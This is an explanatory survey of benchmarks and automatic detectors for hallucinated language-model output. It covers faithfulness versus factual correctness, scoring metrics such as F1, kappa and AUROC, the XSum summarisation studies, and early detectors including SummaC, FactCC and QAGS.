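# Detecting hallucinated answers: benchmarks from faithful summarisation to HaluEval and its successors

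## What it means to label a whole answer as hallucinated

Language models produce fluent text, some of which is false or has no basis in the documents supplied to the model. Researchers call such content hallucination. It matters most where people act on what they read. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a summary of a patient's medical form, where a hallucinated detail could put the patient at risk. Readers can't spot hallucination from the fluency of the text, so researchers have built detectors, which take an output and return a verdict or a score for hallucination. They test detectors on benchmarks, which are collections of outputs that have already been labelled. The first of these, from around 2020, contained summaries of news articles. HaluEval, released in 2023, also covered question answering and dialogue,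 and later researchers have audited it and built replacements. Much of this work uses answer-level labels, meaning a single yes-or-no label for the whole output.

The word "hallucination" has no settled meaning. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Used broadly, the word covers both content that a given source does not support and content that is false. Benchmark designers have to specify which they mean, because even an ordinary answer can fit one meaning but not the other.

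### One source, three answers

Suppose a model receives the following text, adapted from an example in Ji and colleagues' survey:

> The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first vaccine for Ebola in 2019, five years after the outbreak of 2014.

A user asks when the FDA approved the vaccine. Here are three possible answers.

| Answer | Does the text support all of it? | Is all of it true? |
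|---|---|---|
| "In 2021." | No, the text gives 2019 | No |
| "In 2019. Pfizer makes the vaccine." | No, the text names no manufacturer | No, Merck makes it |
| "In 2019. Merck makes the vaccine." | No, the text names no manufacturer | Yes |

An answer is faithful if the given text supports everything in it. It is factually correct if everything in it is true of the world, whether or not the text mentions it. All three answers are unfaithful, but only the first two are factually incorrect. The Merck answer is true, and many readers would find it more useful than a bare "2019", but it counts as hallucinated under a strict faithfulness label.

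The answer "2021" contains an intrinsic hallucination because it misrepresents the text. The remarks about Pfizer and Merck are extrinsic hallucinations because they add something the text does not contain. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) established this distinction in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, a study of news summaries. Extrinsic content in this sense can be true. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, use "extrinsic" differently, for content that is inconsistent with a model's training data.

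Faithfulness and factual correctness also differ when the source is wrong. In one of Bang and colleagues' examples, a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. A model that answers "Mars" is faithful to the document but factually wrong, and the correct answer, "Paris", is unfaithful.

Which criterion to use depends on the task. A summary should stick to its article. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches passages for the question and places them in the model's prompt, and the answer should stick to those passages. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a corpus of RAG answers, counts unsupported additions as hallucinations even where they might be true, such as a remark that a restaurant takes credit cards, because models often get such details wrong. It tags these additions separately so that anyone with a different standard can treat them differently.

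For a general-knowledge question, the "source" is usually a reference answer, which the dataset stores as correct. It is often only a few words long, so almost any full sentence goes beyond it. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* that if such a benchmark is meant to measure factual correctness, labelling answers for faithfulness will count correct elaborations as errors.

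Researchers in different fields can reach opposite verdicts on the same answer. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a passage that gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model that replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in general question answering might accept it as true. Liu and colleagues want every benchmark to specify its reference "world", the body of facts used to check claims, and a rule for which source prevails when sources conflict.

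### Producing, recognising and testing

A production test gives a model a task and measures how often its own answers contain hallucinations. Bang and colleagues' HalluLens is a production test, and some of its questions are about things that do not exist, which the model should decline to answer. In a recognition test, the model only has to decide whether an existing text contains a hallucination. HaluEval's best-known scores measure recognition. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other, so a low recognition score does not mean that the model hallucinates often.

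A detector, which may be a language model or something as simple as a count of shared words, only gives a verdict on each answer. To test it, researchers compare its verdicts with labels, so the result depends on the labels as much as on the detector. Suppose the labels mark whether an answer is faithful to its source, but the detector looks up facts on the web. The detector will pass the Merck answer because it is true, and the benchmark will count this as a missed hallucination.

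There is a mathematical link between producing errors and recognising them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, observe that writing a valid answer implicitly involves deciding, for each candidate, whether it is valid. They set up a classification problem in which half of the items are valid texts and half are random errors, and turn a language model into a classifier by accepting any text to which the model assigns a probability above a fixed threshold. They then prove that

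error rate in production ≥ 2 × (error rate in classification) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of erroneous ones, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities are calibrated. When both corrections are small, the model produces errors at least about twice as often as it misclassifies. The theorem concerns the probabilities inside the model, so it does not predict how well a chatbot will do when somebody shows it a text and asks whether the text is true. On that question there is older experimental evidence. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 could identify 67% and 87% of their own mistakes, on questions chosen because the models often answered them wrongly and then defended the wrong answer.

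### One bad claim condemns the answer

Most answers make several claims, so labelling a whole answer requires a rule for combining them. Usually, one bad claim is enough to label the answer hallucinated. Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated if the document did not support every span of it. Valjakka and colleagues apply the same rule to factual correctness, so a wrong detail makes the answer hallucinated even if the core answer is correct. An answer that gives the right year but the wrong manufacturer therefore gets the same label as one that is entirely wrong.

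An answer is often labelled "hallucinated" because of a single error. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a corpus of 4,000 Arabic answers, 1,789 are labelled "hallucinated", and only 22.1% of those have more than one marked error.

The rule also makes the label sensitive to length. Suppose that each claim is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. One claim is then sound with probability 1 − p, and all n claims in an answer are sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The rule condemns the answer with probability

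1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At p = 2%, the chance of at least one false claim is about 10% for an answer of 5 claims and about 64% for an answer of 50, even though the model is equally reliable per claim. Real measurements show a similar gap between claims and answers. *The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that on biomedical questions an average of 3.64% of the statements in a ChatGPT answer were false, while 14.66% of the answers contained at least one false statement.

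The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the error rate is constant. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on both assumptions in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They had GPT-4o write biographies of different lengths, split them into single facts and checked each fact against Wikipedia and Google Search. Errors were fairly independent, with a correlation of only about 0.1 between neighbouring facts and close to zero between more distant ones. But the error rate rose with length, as the share of supported facts fell from 94.5% in biographies of about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500 words. They attribute the decline mainly to the model running out of facts it can state reliably.

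Longer answers thus contain more claims, and each claim is somewhat more likely to be wrong. With an error rate of 9.5%, the formula implies that more than 99% of answers with 50 claims would be labelled hallucinated. The true figure is probably lower, because errors will cluster in biographies of obscure people and leave some of the others without errors. Even so, a yes-or-no label at that length separates very few answers from the rest, and an answer with one error gets the same label as an answer with twenty.

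### Entailment models and ROUGE

Two older tools are often used both to detect hallucinations and to produce labels. One is the entailment model, or NLI model (for natural language inference), which takes a pair of texts, the premise and the hypothesis, and classifies whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Such models became practical once large training sets existed. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) provided 570,000 labelled sentence pairs, which people had written based on image captions.

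To use an entailment model as a detector, one enters the source as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis, and flags the answer if the probability of entailment is below a threshold, such as 0.5. This tests whether the answer is faithful to the source. With the Ebola text as the premise, both "Pfizer makes the vaccine" and "Merck makes the vaccine" should be labelled neutral, because nothing in the text supports one over the other. The training data was also flawed. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reported that a classifier could often find the right label without seeing the premise because, for example, people tended to use negation when they wrote contradictions.

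ROUGE is a cruder family of scores, which *ROUGE* (2004) introduced for evaluating machine summaries. The scores count the words or word sequences that a summary shares with summaries written by people. ROUGE-1, the simplest, counts single words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Because ROUGE measures similarity of wording, it can give a high score to a hallucination that differs from the truth by one word. For example, if the reference answer is "The FDA approved it in 2019", the wrong answer "The FDA approved it in 2021" contains five of its six words and gets a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.83. The right answer "2019" contains only one of the six and gets 0.17.

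### Scoring a detector

In a hypothetical test set of 100 answers, 20 are hallucinated, so the base rate (the share of hallucinated answers) is 20%. A detector flags 30 answers, of which 15 are hallucinated.

| | Hallucinated | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 15/30 = 0.50. Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector catches, 15/20 = 0.75. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.60 here. It is low if either precision or recall is low. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, (15 + 65)/100 = 80%.

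A detector that flags nothing would also have an accuracy of 80%, because it would be right about all 80 sound answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. A detector that flags 30% of answers at random would agree with the labels on 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 62% of them. The real detector agrees on 80%, so its kappa is (0.80 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62), or about 0.47. For the detector that flags nothing, chance agreement is itself 80%, so kappa is 0.

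Researchers also use kappa to check the labels, by having two people label the same answers. Valjakka and colleagues obtained 0.81 on 300 answers to general-knowledge questions, and the two annotators in *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a shared task on hallucination detection, reached 0.94 or more for each of 17 models. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), three people marked unsupported spans in each response, and Fleiss' kappa, a related statistic for more than two labellers, was only 0.39 to 0.55 for the response as a whole. When agreement is that low, a detector's score is hard to interpret, because some of its apparent errors will be on responses that people also label differently.

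Precision and F1 depend heavily on the base rate. The detector in the example catches 75% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 19% of sound ones. With those same rates, its precision would rise from 0.50 to 0.80 if half of the answers in the test set were hallucinated, and fall to about 0.17 if only 5% were. A high base rate also gives a high F1 to a detector that flags everything, since its recall is perfect and its precision equals the base rate. Niu and colleagues prompted GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, to detect hallucinations in short business descriptions written from structured records. Its recall was 100% and its precision 64.3%. In their corpus as a whole, 68.6% of such descriptions contain a hallucination, so flagging every one would have worked about as well.

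All of these scores require a yes-or-no label for each answer. Many detectors instead return a number, such as a probability of hallucination, so someone has to choose a threshold above which answers are flagged. A low threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of hallucinated answers caught against the share of sound answers wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half.

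Suppose two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each hallucinated answer with each sound one gives six pairs. The hallucinated answer scores higher in five of them, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. AUROC also does not depend on the base rate, which makes it easier to compare across test sets than F1, although a set with easier examples will still produce higher values.

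In practice, detectors' AUROC values cover almost the whole range from chance (0.5) to perfect (1). *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) compares several detectors on one model's answers to questions about scientists. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.53. A checker with access to the scientists' full profiles reached 0.99. Anyone using either detector still has to choose a threshold, and can't do so from the AUROC alone.

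## 2018 to 2020: finding that summarisers invent content

In the late 2010s, researchers trained neural summarisers to imitate human-written summaries. Given an article, a model learned to assign a high probability to each successive word of the reference summary. Researchers then ranked the systems by ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the reference. Neither the training nor the ranking checked whether the article supported what the system wrote, so ROUGE scores could rise while much of the text had no basis in the article.

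The main study of the problem used XSum (short for "extreme summarization"), a dataset that Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) introduced in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* They built it from 226,711 BBC articles, using each article's introductory sentence, usually written by the article's author, as the reference summary and the rest of the article as the input.

Narayan and colleagues wanted XSum to be a task that a system couldn't solve by copying. On earlier news datasets, a system could earn high ROUGE scores by copying the first few sentences of an article. In XSum, 36% of the words in the reference summaries do not appear in the article, compared with 17% for the CNN and Daily Mail datasets. Narayan and colleagues took this as evidence that the XSum summaries reworded their articles more, but new words can also introduce facts that are not in the article. They asked people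 which systems' summaries they preferred and how much key information the summaries kept, but did not have them count unsupported statements.

### An early warning from headlines

In *Faithful to the Original*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2017) checked a standard neural system on a simpler task, writing a headline from the first sentence of a news story. They compared 100 sentences from the test set with the headlines the system wrote for them. They judged 68 headlines faithful and 27 "fake", and the other 5 were too incomplete to judge. In their abstract, they report the problem in "nearly 30%" of outputs.

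One of the sentences reported a delay in the repatriation of Bosnian Muslims after the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) pulled out of a scheme to return refugees to their homes. The system wrote "bosnian moslems postponed after unhcr pulled out of bosnia". This wrongly says that the agency left the country, and that the people rather than their repatriation were postponed. The reference headline was "repatriation of bosnian moslems postponed". Four of its five words appear in the system's nine-word headline, so recall is 4/5, precision is 4/9 and the ROUGE-1 F1 score is 0.57. The system's average on the test set was 0.34, so this false headline scored well above average.

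Cao and colleagues noticed that the system tended to attach a verb to the nearest noun. They built a version that also received a list of facts extracted from the sentence, stating who did what, and the number of fake headlines fell from 27 to 6 out of 100. The sample was small and each input was a single sentence, but a 2019 study of three newer summarisers, which Ji and colleagues cite, found hallucinated content in a similar share of summaries, 25%.

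### Five hundred BBC articles

Maynez and colleagues carried out a much larger study with XSum. They drew 500 articles at random from the test set and collected a summary of each from four systems:

- PTGEN, a recurrent network that can copy words from the article
- TCONVS2S, the convolutional network that Narayan and colleagues had built for XSum
- TRANS2S, a Transformer trained on XSum from scratch
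- BERTS2S, a similar Transformer that started from the weights of BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of general text.

With the journalists' own introductory sentences as a fifth set, this gave 2,500 pairs of article and summary.

One article reported that Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative MP, had won his party's nomination for mayor of London. It named Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival and Boris Johnson as the current mayor.

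| System | Summary | ROUGE-1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTGEN | "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London …" | 0.46 | Wrong party, first name and event |
| TCONVS2S | "Former London mayoral candidate Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to stand …" | 0.50 | Nothing in the article makes him a former candidate |
| TRANS2S | "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan has been chosen as the candidate …" | 0.35 | Khan was not a former mayor, and the article is about Goldsmith's selection |
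| BERTS2S | "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election." | 0.67 | None |

All four summaries are fluent and on topic. PTGEN's average ROUGE-1 over the 500 articles was 0.30, so its summary about a non-existent UKIP leader scored well above its average. The journalist's sentence also included the year of the election, 2016, which was not in the article.

Three trained annotators read each article and its summary, marked every span of the summary that the article did not support, and labelled each span intrinsic or extrinsic. They were told to ignore the quality of the writing. Paraphrases and inferences from the article did not count as hallucinations. In a second study, three annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google Search to judge whether each hallucinated system summary was true. Maynez and colleagues left out the journalists' summaries because they presumed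 these were true.

| Percentage of summaries | PTGEN | TCONVS2S | TRANS2S | BERTS2S | Journalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any hallucination | 75.3 | 78.5 | 79.3 | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| Intrinsic | 19.9 | 17.7 | 19.1 | 16.9 | 7.4 |
| Extrinsic | 63.3 | 71.5 | 68.1 | 64.1 | 73.1 |
| Faithful | 24.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 | 26.9 | 23.1 |
| Faithful or true | 27.3 | 26.9 | 25.3 | 34.7 | not tested |

Between 73.1% and 79.3% of the systems' summaries contained a hallucination, as did 76.9% of the journalists' sentences. Some later papers give the study's main hallucination rate as 30%, which matches none of the hallucination rates in its tables and may come from confusion with *Faithful to the Original*.

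The cautious counting rule treats a summary as hallucinated only if all three annotators marked at least one word in common. About 1,530 of the 2,000 system summaries met this condition, but 1,869 had at least one marked hallucination and so went into the second study. Counting a mark from any single annotator would therefore presumably have given a rate of about 93%. Agreement was reasonable, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.67 to 0.73 when annotators sorted words into faithful, intrinsic and extrinsic.

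Few of the hallucinated summaries turned out to be true. All three annotators accepted 7.8% of the 500 BERTS2S summaries as hallucinated but true, or about one in nine of the model's hallucinated summaries. For PTGEN, the share was about one in 29. Maynez and colleagues attribute the higher share for BERTS2S to BERT's pretraining on a large amount of text about the world.

### Why the journalists' sentences fail

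The journalists' stories were accurate, but Narayan and colleagues had cut the opening sentence off each article to use as its summary, and that sentence is often the only place where the BBC gives a person's full name, age or job. *XL-Sum* (2021), a later dataset of BBC articles in 44 languages, also uses the BBC's opening text as summaries, and describes it as the author's attempt to convey the main story in one small paragraph. A journalist writing such an opening has no reason to leave out a fact just because the remaining paragraphs don't repeat it.

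In *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) re-examined the 500 sentences written by journalists to see what kind of detail was missing from the articles. They found extrinsic hallucinations involving named entities, such as people and places, in 35.9% of the sentences, and ones involving numbers or quantities in 18.2%.

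A system trained on such pairs has to learn to produce details that aren't in its input. The table fits this account, since the systems added extrinsic content about as often as the journalists did. The journalists presumably knew their additions were true, while the systems' additions were mostly wrong. Training data explains less of the intrinsic errors, where a summary misrepresents the article. These appeared in 17% to 20% of the systems' summaries and 7.4% of the journalists', a difference Maynez and colleagues attribute to the models' poor grasp of the document as a whole.

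*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) later gave more direct evidence about the effect of the references. It tested Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. When the model was asked for a one-sentence summary of an XSum article without examples, annotators rated 97% of its summaries faithful. When it was first shown five XSum articles with their reference summaries, the figure fell to 77%. The same change on the CNN and Daily Mail data, where the references are better, lowered it only from 99% to 98%. Pegasus, a smaller model fine-tuned on XSum, scored 57%, and the XSum references themselves scored 37%. The five examples may have changed the model's style in other ways, since its summaries also became more coherent, but the difference between the datasets suggests that the XSum references led it to add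 unsupported detail.

*Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) also raises the possibility that scraped references are "impossible examples" that encourage hallucination. Carefully written human summaries of news articles scored about 0.23 higher than XL-Sum's references on the paper's two automatic consistency checks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Poor references also distort the rankings. Zhang and colleagues found that the rank correlation between systems' ROUGE-L scores and their faithfulness was 0.54 on the CNN and Daily Mail data but −0.27 on XSum, where systems with higher scores tended to be slightly less faithful. An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how this can happen. Their program tried to correct summaries from BART, another pretrained model, by replacing names and numbers that were missing from the article with ones that appeared in it. In a sample of 95 changed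 summaries, the share that annotators judged faithful rose from 23.8% to 59.5%. Yet ROUGE-L for the changed summaries fell from 0.386 to 0.366, because some of BART's unsupported details had matched those in the journalist's reference summary.

### Looking for a better score than ROUGE

Maynez and colleagues tested whether any automatic score matched their annotators' judgements. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they are in the same order.

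| Score | Correlation with faithfulness | Correlation with truth |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.431 | 0.264 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| BERTScore | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| Question answering | 0.044 | 0.027 |

BERTScore compares the summary with the reference by similarity of meaning between words, so it inherits the faults of the reference. The entailment score comes from an NLI model that compares the summary with the article itself. This score did best, even though the model was trained on pairs of single sentences and the BBC articles average more than 400 words. It was still far from reliable, labelling 41.8% of BERTS2S's summaries as entailed when the annotators found only 26.9% faithful.

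For the question-answering score, one program generated questions from the summary and another answered them from the article. The summary got credit if these answers matched its own. This method can fail when the question contains the hallucination. One TCONVS2S summary reported the collapse of a coal mine in South Yorkshire "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The first program generated a question about what type of mine had collapsed, the second found the answer "coal" in the article, and the hallucinated summary passed. The poor result therefore reflects this pipeline and its very short summaries, and researchers soon built better question-based detectors alongside new entailment-based ones.

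Maynez and colleagues also used entailment to choose among summaries. For each article, they took the four systems' outputs and kept the one with the highest probability of entailment. This raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9%, for BERTS2S alone, to 31.5%. ROUGE-1 fell from 0.38 to 0.36, partly because the other three systems had lower ROUGE scores than BERTS2S. Fine-tuning the entailment model on the annotators' labels raised the faithful share only to 31.7%, but recovered about half of the lost ROUGE. Maynez and colleagues warn against using entailment as the only measure of quality, since a system could get a perfect score by copying the first sentence of every article.

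### Are true additions acceptable?

A summary may add a true fact that the article doesn't mention, such as that an election took place in 2016. Maynez and colleagues argue that the summary should not lose credit for this, because people draw on background knowledge when they summarise. A good sports report, for example, reflects an understanding of the game. In their view, hallucinations are acceptable if they lead to better summaries that are true, though they acknowledge that researchers had reached no consensus on this.

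On the stricter view, a summary may contain only what its source supports. *Faithful to the Original* requires summaries to agree with the facts expressed in the source, and Chen and colleagues define a faithful summary as one that the source entails. Strictly enforcing this view can introduce errors, as an example from Chen and colleagues' correction program shows. BART had correctly written that Helmut Kohl, the former German chancellor, died at the age of 87. The article did not give his age, so the program replaced 87 with 39, another number from the article.

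How much a summariser's additions matter depends on how often they are true. In *Hallucinated but Factual!*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) labelled 2,838 names, dates, numbers and other entities in 800 BART summaries of XSum articles. The articles neither supported nor contradicted 862 of these, and 441 of those (51%) were true. In one summary, BART had expanded the article's "Mr Juncker" to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which helps a reader who doesn't know him.

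This figure and the far less favourable one in nine that Maynez and colleagues found for BERTS2S measure different things. Cao, Dong and Cheung judged each entity separately and excluded those that misrepresented the article. Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries, so a summary with one false detail counted as false, however many true ones it had. BART was also a newer model and may have learned more facts.

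The finding gives some support to both sides. A strict label counts 441 true details as errors. But a reader who has only the summary can't tell these from the 421 details that were false or that nobody could verify, and has little reason to rely on any of them when only about half are known to be true. Tolerating true additions is easier to defend when someone checks them against outside evidence, but checking makes labelling slower and more expensive.

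### Comparisons with later language models

The hallucination rates of 73% to 79% are out of date because they describe small models that researchers trained on XSum's flawed references. Newer language models can summarise an article on request without such training. When Zhang and colleagues tested Instruct Davinci without showing it any XSum examples, annotators judged 97% of its summaries faithful. They also rated its summaries about as highly overall as new ones that the researchers had commissioned from freelance writers.

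Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, went further and concluded that language models had overtaken people. They compared GPT-4 with human-written references on five tasks of 50 examples each. For summaries of several news articles, they found 5 hallucinated sentences in GPT-4's output and 62 in the references. The counts were 8 and 13 for single news articles, and 16 and 15 for summaries in another language. But they had built their news datasets by the same methods as existing ones, so the references could have the same weakness as XSum's. Extrinsic hallucinations made up 73% of those in the references for multi-article news and 89% for computer code, the tasks where the references did worst. Pu and colleagues did not report how many of these extrinsic hallucinations were true.

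Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, reached the opposite conclusion with five recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their annotators compared summaries of 1,820 sources, ranging from Chinese novels to EU laws, without knowing which ones people had written. The annotators preferred the human summary to each model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. They also rated the human summaries more faithful, but rated those by GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent.

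The dispute over true additions that are absent from the source came up again when Liu and colleagues used automatic checkers to measure the share of supported claims in each summary. With only the source as evidence, human summaries scored about 0.06 higher than the models' average on four of the five datasets. The exception was SciNews, which pairs research papers with news articles for general readers, where human summaries scored 0.69 and the models averaged 0.74. Science writers often explain background that a paper takes for granted, and a source-only check counts these explanations as unsupported. When the checkers could also use evidence from the web, human summaries scored higher on SciNews too.

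## 2019 to 2021: the first automatic detectors of unfaithful summaries

Finding unsupported statements in summaries by hand is slow and expensive. Around 2019, researchers began building programs to find them by comparing each summary with its article. They tried three approaches: applying entailment models, training classifiers on artificial errors, and asking questions about the summary.

One real error can illustrate all three. Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, quote from an article that began roughly like this:

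> The world's oldest person has died, a few weeks after her 117th birthday. She was born on March 5, 1898, and lived through two world wars.

A summariser wrote, "The world's oldest person has died on March 5, 1898." This gives her date of birth as her date of death. Every word of the sentence appears in the article, so a program that only looks for words or names missing from the article will not catch the error.

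### Entailment, sentence by sentence

In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (2019), Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues tried using off-the-shelf entailment models to choose among several machine-generated summaries of each article. According to *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019), the method scored every pairing of an article sentence with a summary sentence, then kept the summary with the highest combined score.

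Later papers disagree about whether the reranking in the 2019 study reduced errors. *Falsesum* (Utama, Bambrick and colleagues, 2022) reports that it did not, and *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) says that it could increase them, while Maynez and colleagues describe a substantial improvement. The *Falsesum* account is probably the safest to rely on, since two of its authors also worked on the 2019 study.

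Falke and colleagues also ran a simpler test with 373 article sentences, each paired with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence. Kryściński and colleagues report that five entailment models ranked the incorrect sentence higher in 32% to 43% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

One likely reason is the models' training data. According to Utama and colleagues, the premises in MNLI, a standard entailment dataset, average 22 words, while the articles in one summary test set average 546. Durmus and colleagues also suspect that the models rely on shared words. A model that does so would accept the sentence about the world's oldest person.

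Laban and colleagues addressed the difference in length. Their program, SummaC, splits both texts into sentences and has an entailment model score every pair. For each summary sentence, it keeps only the score of the best-matching article sentence, then averages these best scores. They give this example, with an article of four sentences and a summary of three:

| Probability of entailment | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
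|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Best match** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The bottom row averages 0.67, and the 0.04 shows that nothing in the article supports the third sentence. When the entailment model received the whole article and summary at once, it missed the unsupported sentence and gave a probability of 0.91.

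In the article about the world's oldest person, the first sentence reports the death but gives no date, and the second gives a date, but not the date of death. A good entailment model should therefore give the false summary a low score against both. But SummaC can also give a low score to a correct summary that combines facts from two sentences. "The world's oldest person, who was born in 1898, has died" is true, but neither article sentence entails it alone. Laban and colleagues got slightly better results when they split articles into blocks of two sentences.

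Averaging also hides isolated errors in longer summaries. If nine sentences have a best match of 0.98 and one has 0.04, the average is 0.89, even though a summary with one unfaithful claim is usually counted as unfaithful. The problem is smaller for news summaries, which rarely exceed three sentences.

A second version of SummaC uses all the scores for each summary sentence instead of only the highest. It counts how many scores fall into each of 50 ranges and learns a weight for each range. Laban and colleagues measured both versions by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of consistent summaries a detector accepts and the share of inconsistent ones it flags. A detector that labels every summary the same way scores 50%. On a test set pooled from six datasets, the simple version scored 72.1% and the trained version 74.4%.

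Splitting the text accounted for only part of the improvement. It raised the simple version's score from 56.4% to 70.3% when the entailment model was trained on MNLI alone. When the model was also trained on VitaminC, another entailment dataset, the score was 72.1% with or without splitting, so better training data largely made up for the mismatch in length.

### FactCC: learning from artificial errors

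Kryściński and colleagues wanted to train a classifier specifically for summaries, but no large set of labelled examples existed. Crowdworkers agreed too rarely for their labels to be useful. The team therefore wrote a program to produce labelled examples from CNN and Daily Mail articles. The classifier they trained on these examples is called FactCC. The procedure is as follows:

1. Pick a random sentence from an article and label it consistent.
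2. Translate it into another language, such as French or Chinese, and back into English. Label the resulting paraphrase consistent too.
3. Make false versions of both sentences. Replace a name with another name from the article, replace a number or date with another from the article, swap one pronoun for another, or add or remove a "not". Label these inconsistent.
4. Duplicate or delete random words without changing the labels, so that the classifier learns to tolerate clumsy writing.
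5. Fine-tune BERT to predict the label from the full article and the sentence.

Step 3 could produce something close to the error about the world's oldest person. If the software recognises "a few weeks" as a date, it can replace that phrase with the other date in the article. The result, "The world's oldest person has died, March 5, 1898 after her 117th birthday", is ungrammatical but contains the same mistake. A classifier trained on many such examples may learn to flag the summariser's version.

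The program produced 1,003,355 examples, about half of them inconsistent. For testing, Kryściński and colleagues labelled 503 real sentences from the summaries of ten systems. FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 74.2%, while BERT scored 51.5% when trained on MNLI and 52.1% when trained on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. However, Kryściński and colleagues had removed all neutral pairs from both datasets, which may have weakened the competing models, because neutral is the right label for an unsupported addition.

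FactCC's F1 was only 0.51, partly because few of the test sentences contained errors. Most of its mistakes involved violations of common sense, which are easy for people to spot but hard to generate with rules. It also checks summary sentences one at a time, so it can't catch errors that depend on several of them.

Another version of the classifier highlights the suspect words and the relevant part of the article. With these highlights, crowdworkers took 178 seconds per example on average instead of 225. Agreement between them rose from a kappa of 0.16 to 0.25, which is still low.

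### Checking summaries by asking questions

If a summary is faithful, a question about it should have the same answer in the article. In 2020, two teams built detectors on this idea, FEQA and QAGS. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, describe how QAGS works:

1. Select ten names and noun phrases from the summary.
2. Use a language model to write questions that have these phrases as answers.
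3. Answer each question from the summary, discard those that have no answer there, and keep the 20 most probable questions.
4. Answer the same questions from the article.
5. Compare each pair of answers and average the results.

The comparison uses an F1 score based on shared words, which is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they have no word in common. For N questions, the summary's score is

(1/N) × Σ F1(answer from the article, answer from the summary).

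For the sentence about the world's oldest person, one question might be "When did the world's oldest person die?" The summary's answer is "March 5, 1898", and the article's answer should be "a few weeks after her 117th birthday". These share no words, so the F1 is 0. Another question might be "Who died on March 5, 1898?" Although this question contains the error, the answering model might still reply "the world's oldest person" from both texts, for an F1 of 1 and an average of 0.5. If the model also answered the first question from the article with "March 5, 1898", the only full date there, the false summary would get a perfect score.

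Comparing answers by the words they share adds errors of its own. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a summary changed a knife attacker's name from Usman Khan to Faisal Khan. The F1 was 0.5 despite the wrong name, because the two answers share a surname. In another, the article's answer to where some birds were found was "six separate catacombs" and the summary's was "ancient Egypt". Both answers were correct, but the F1 was 0 because they have no words in common.

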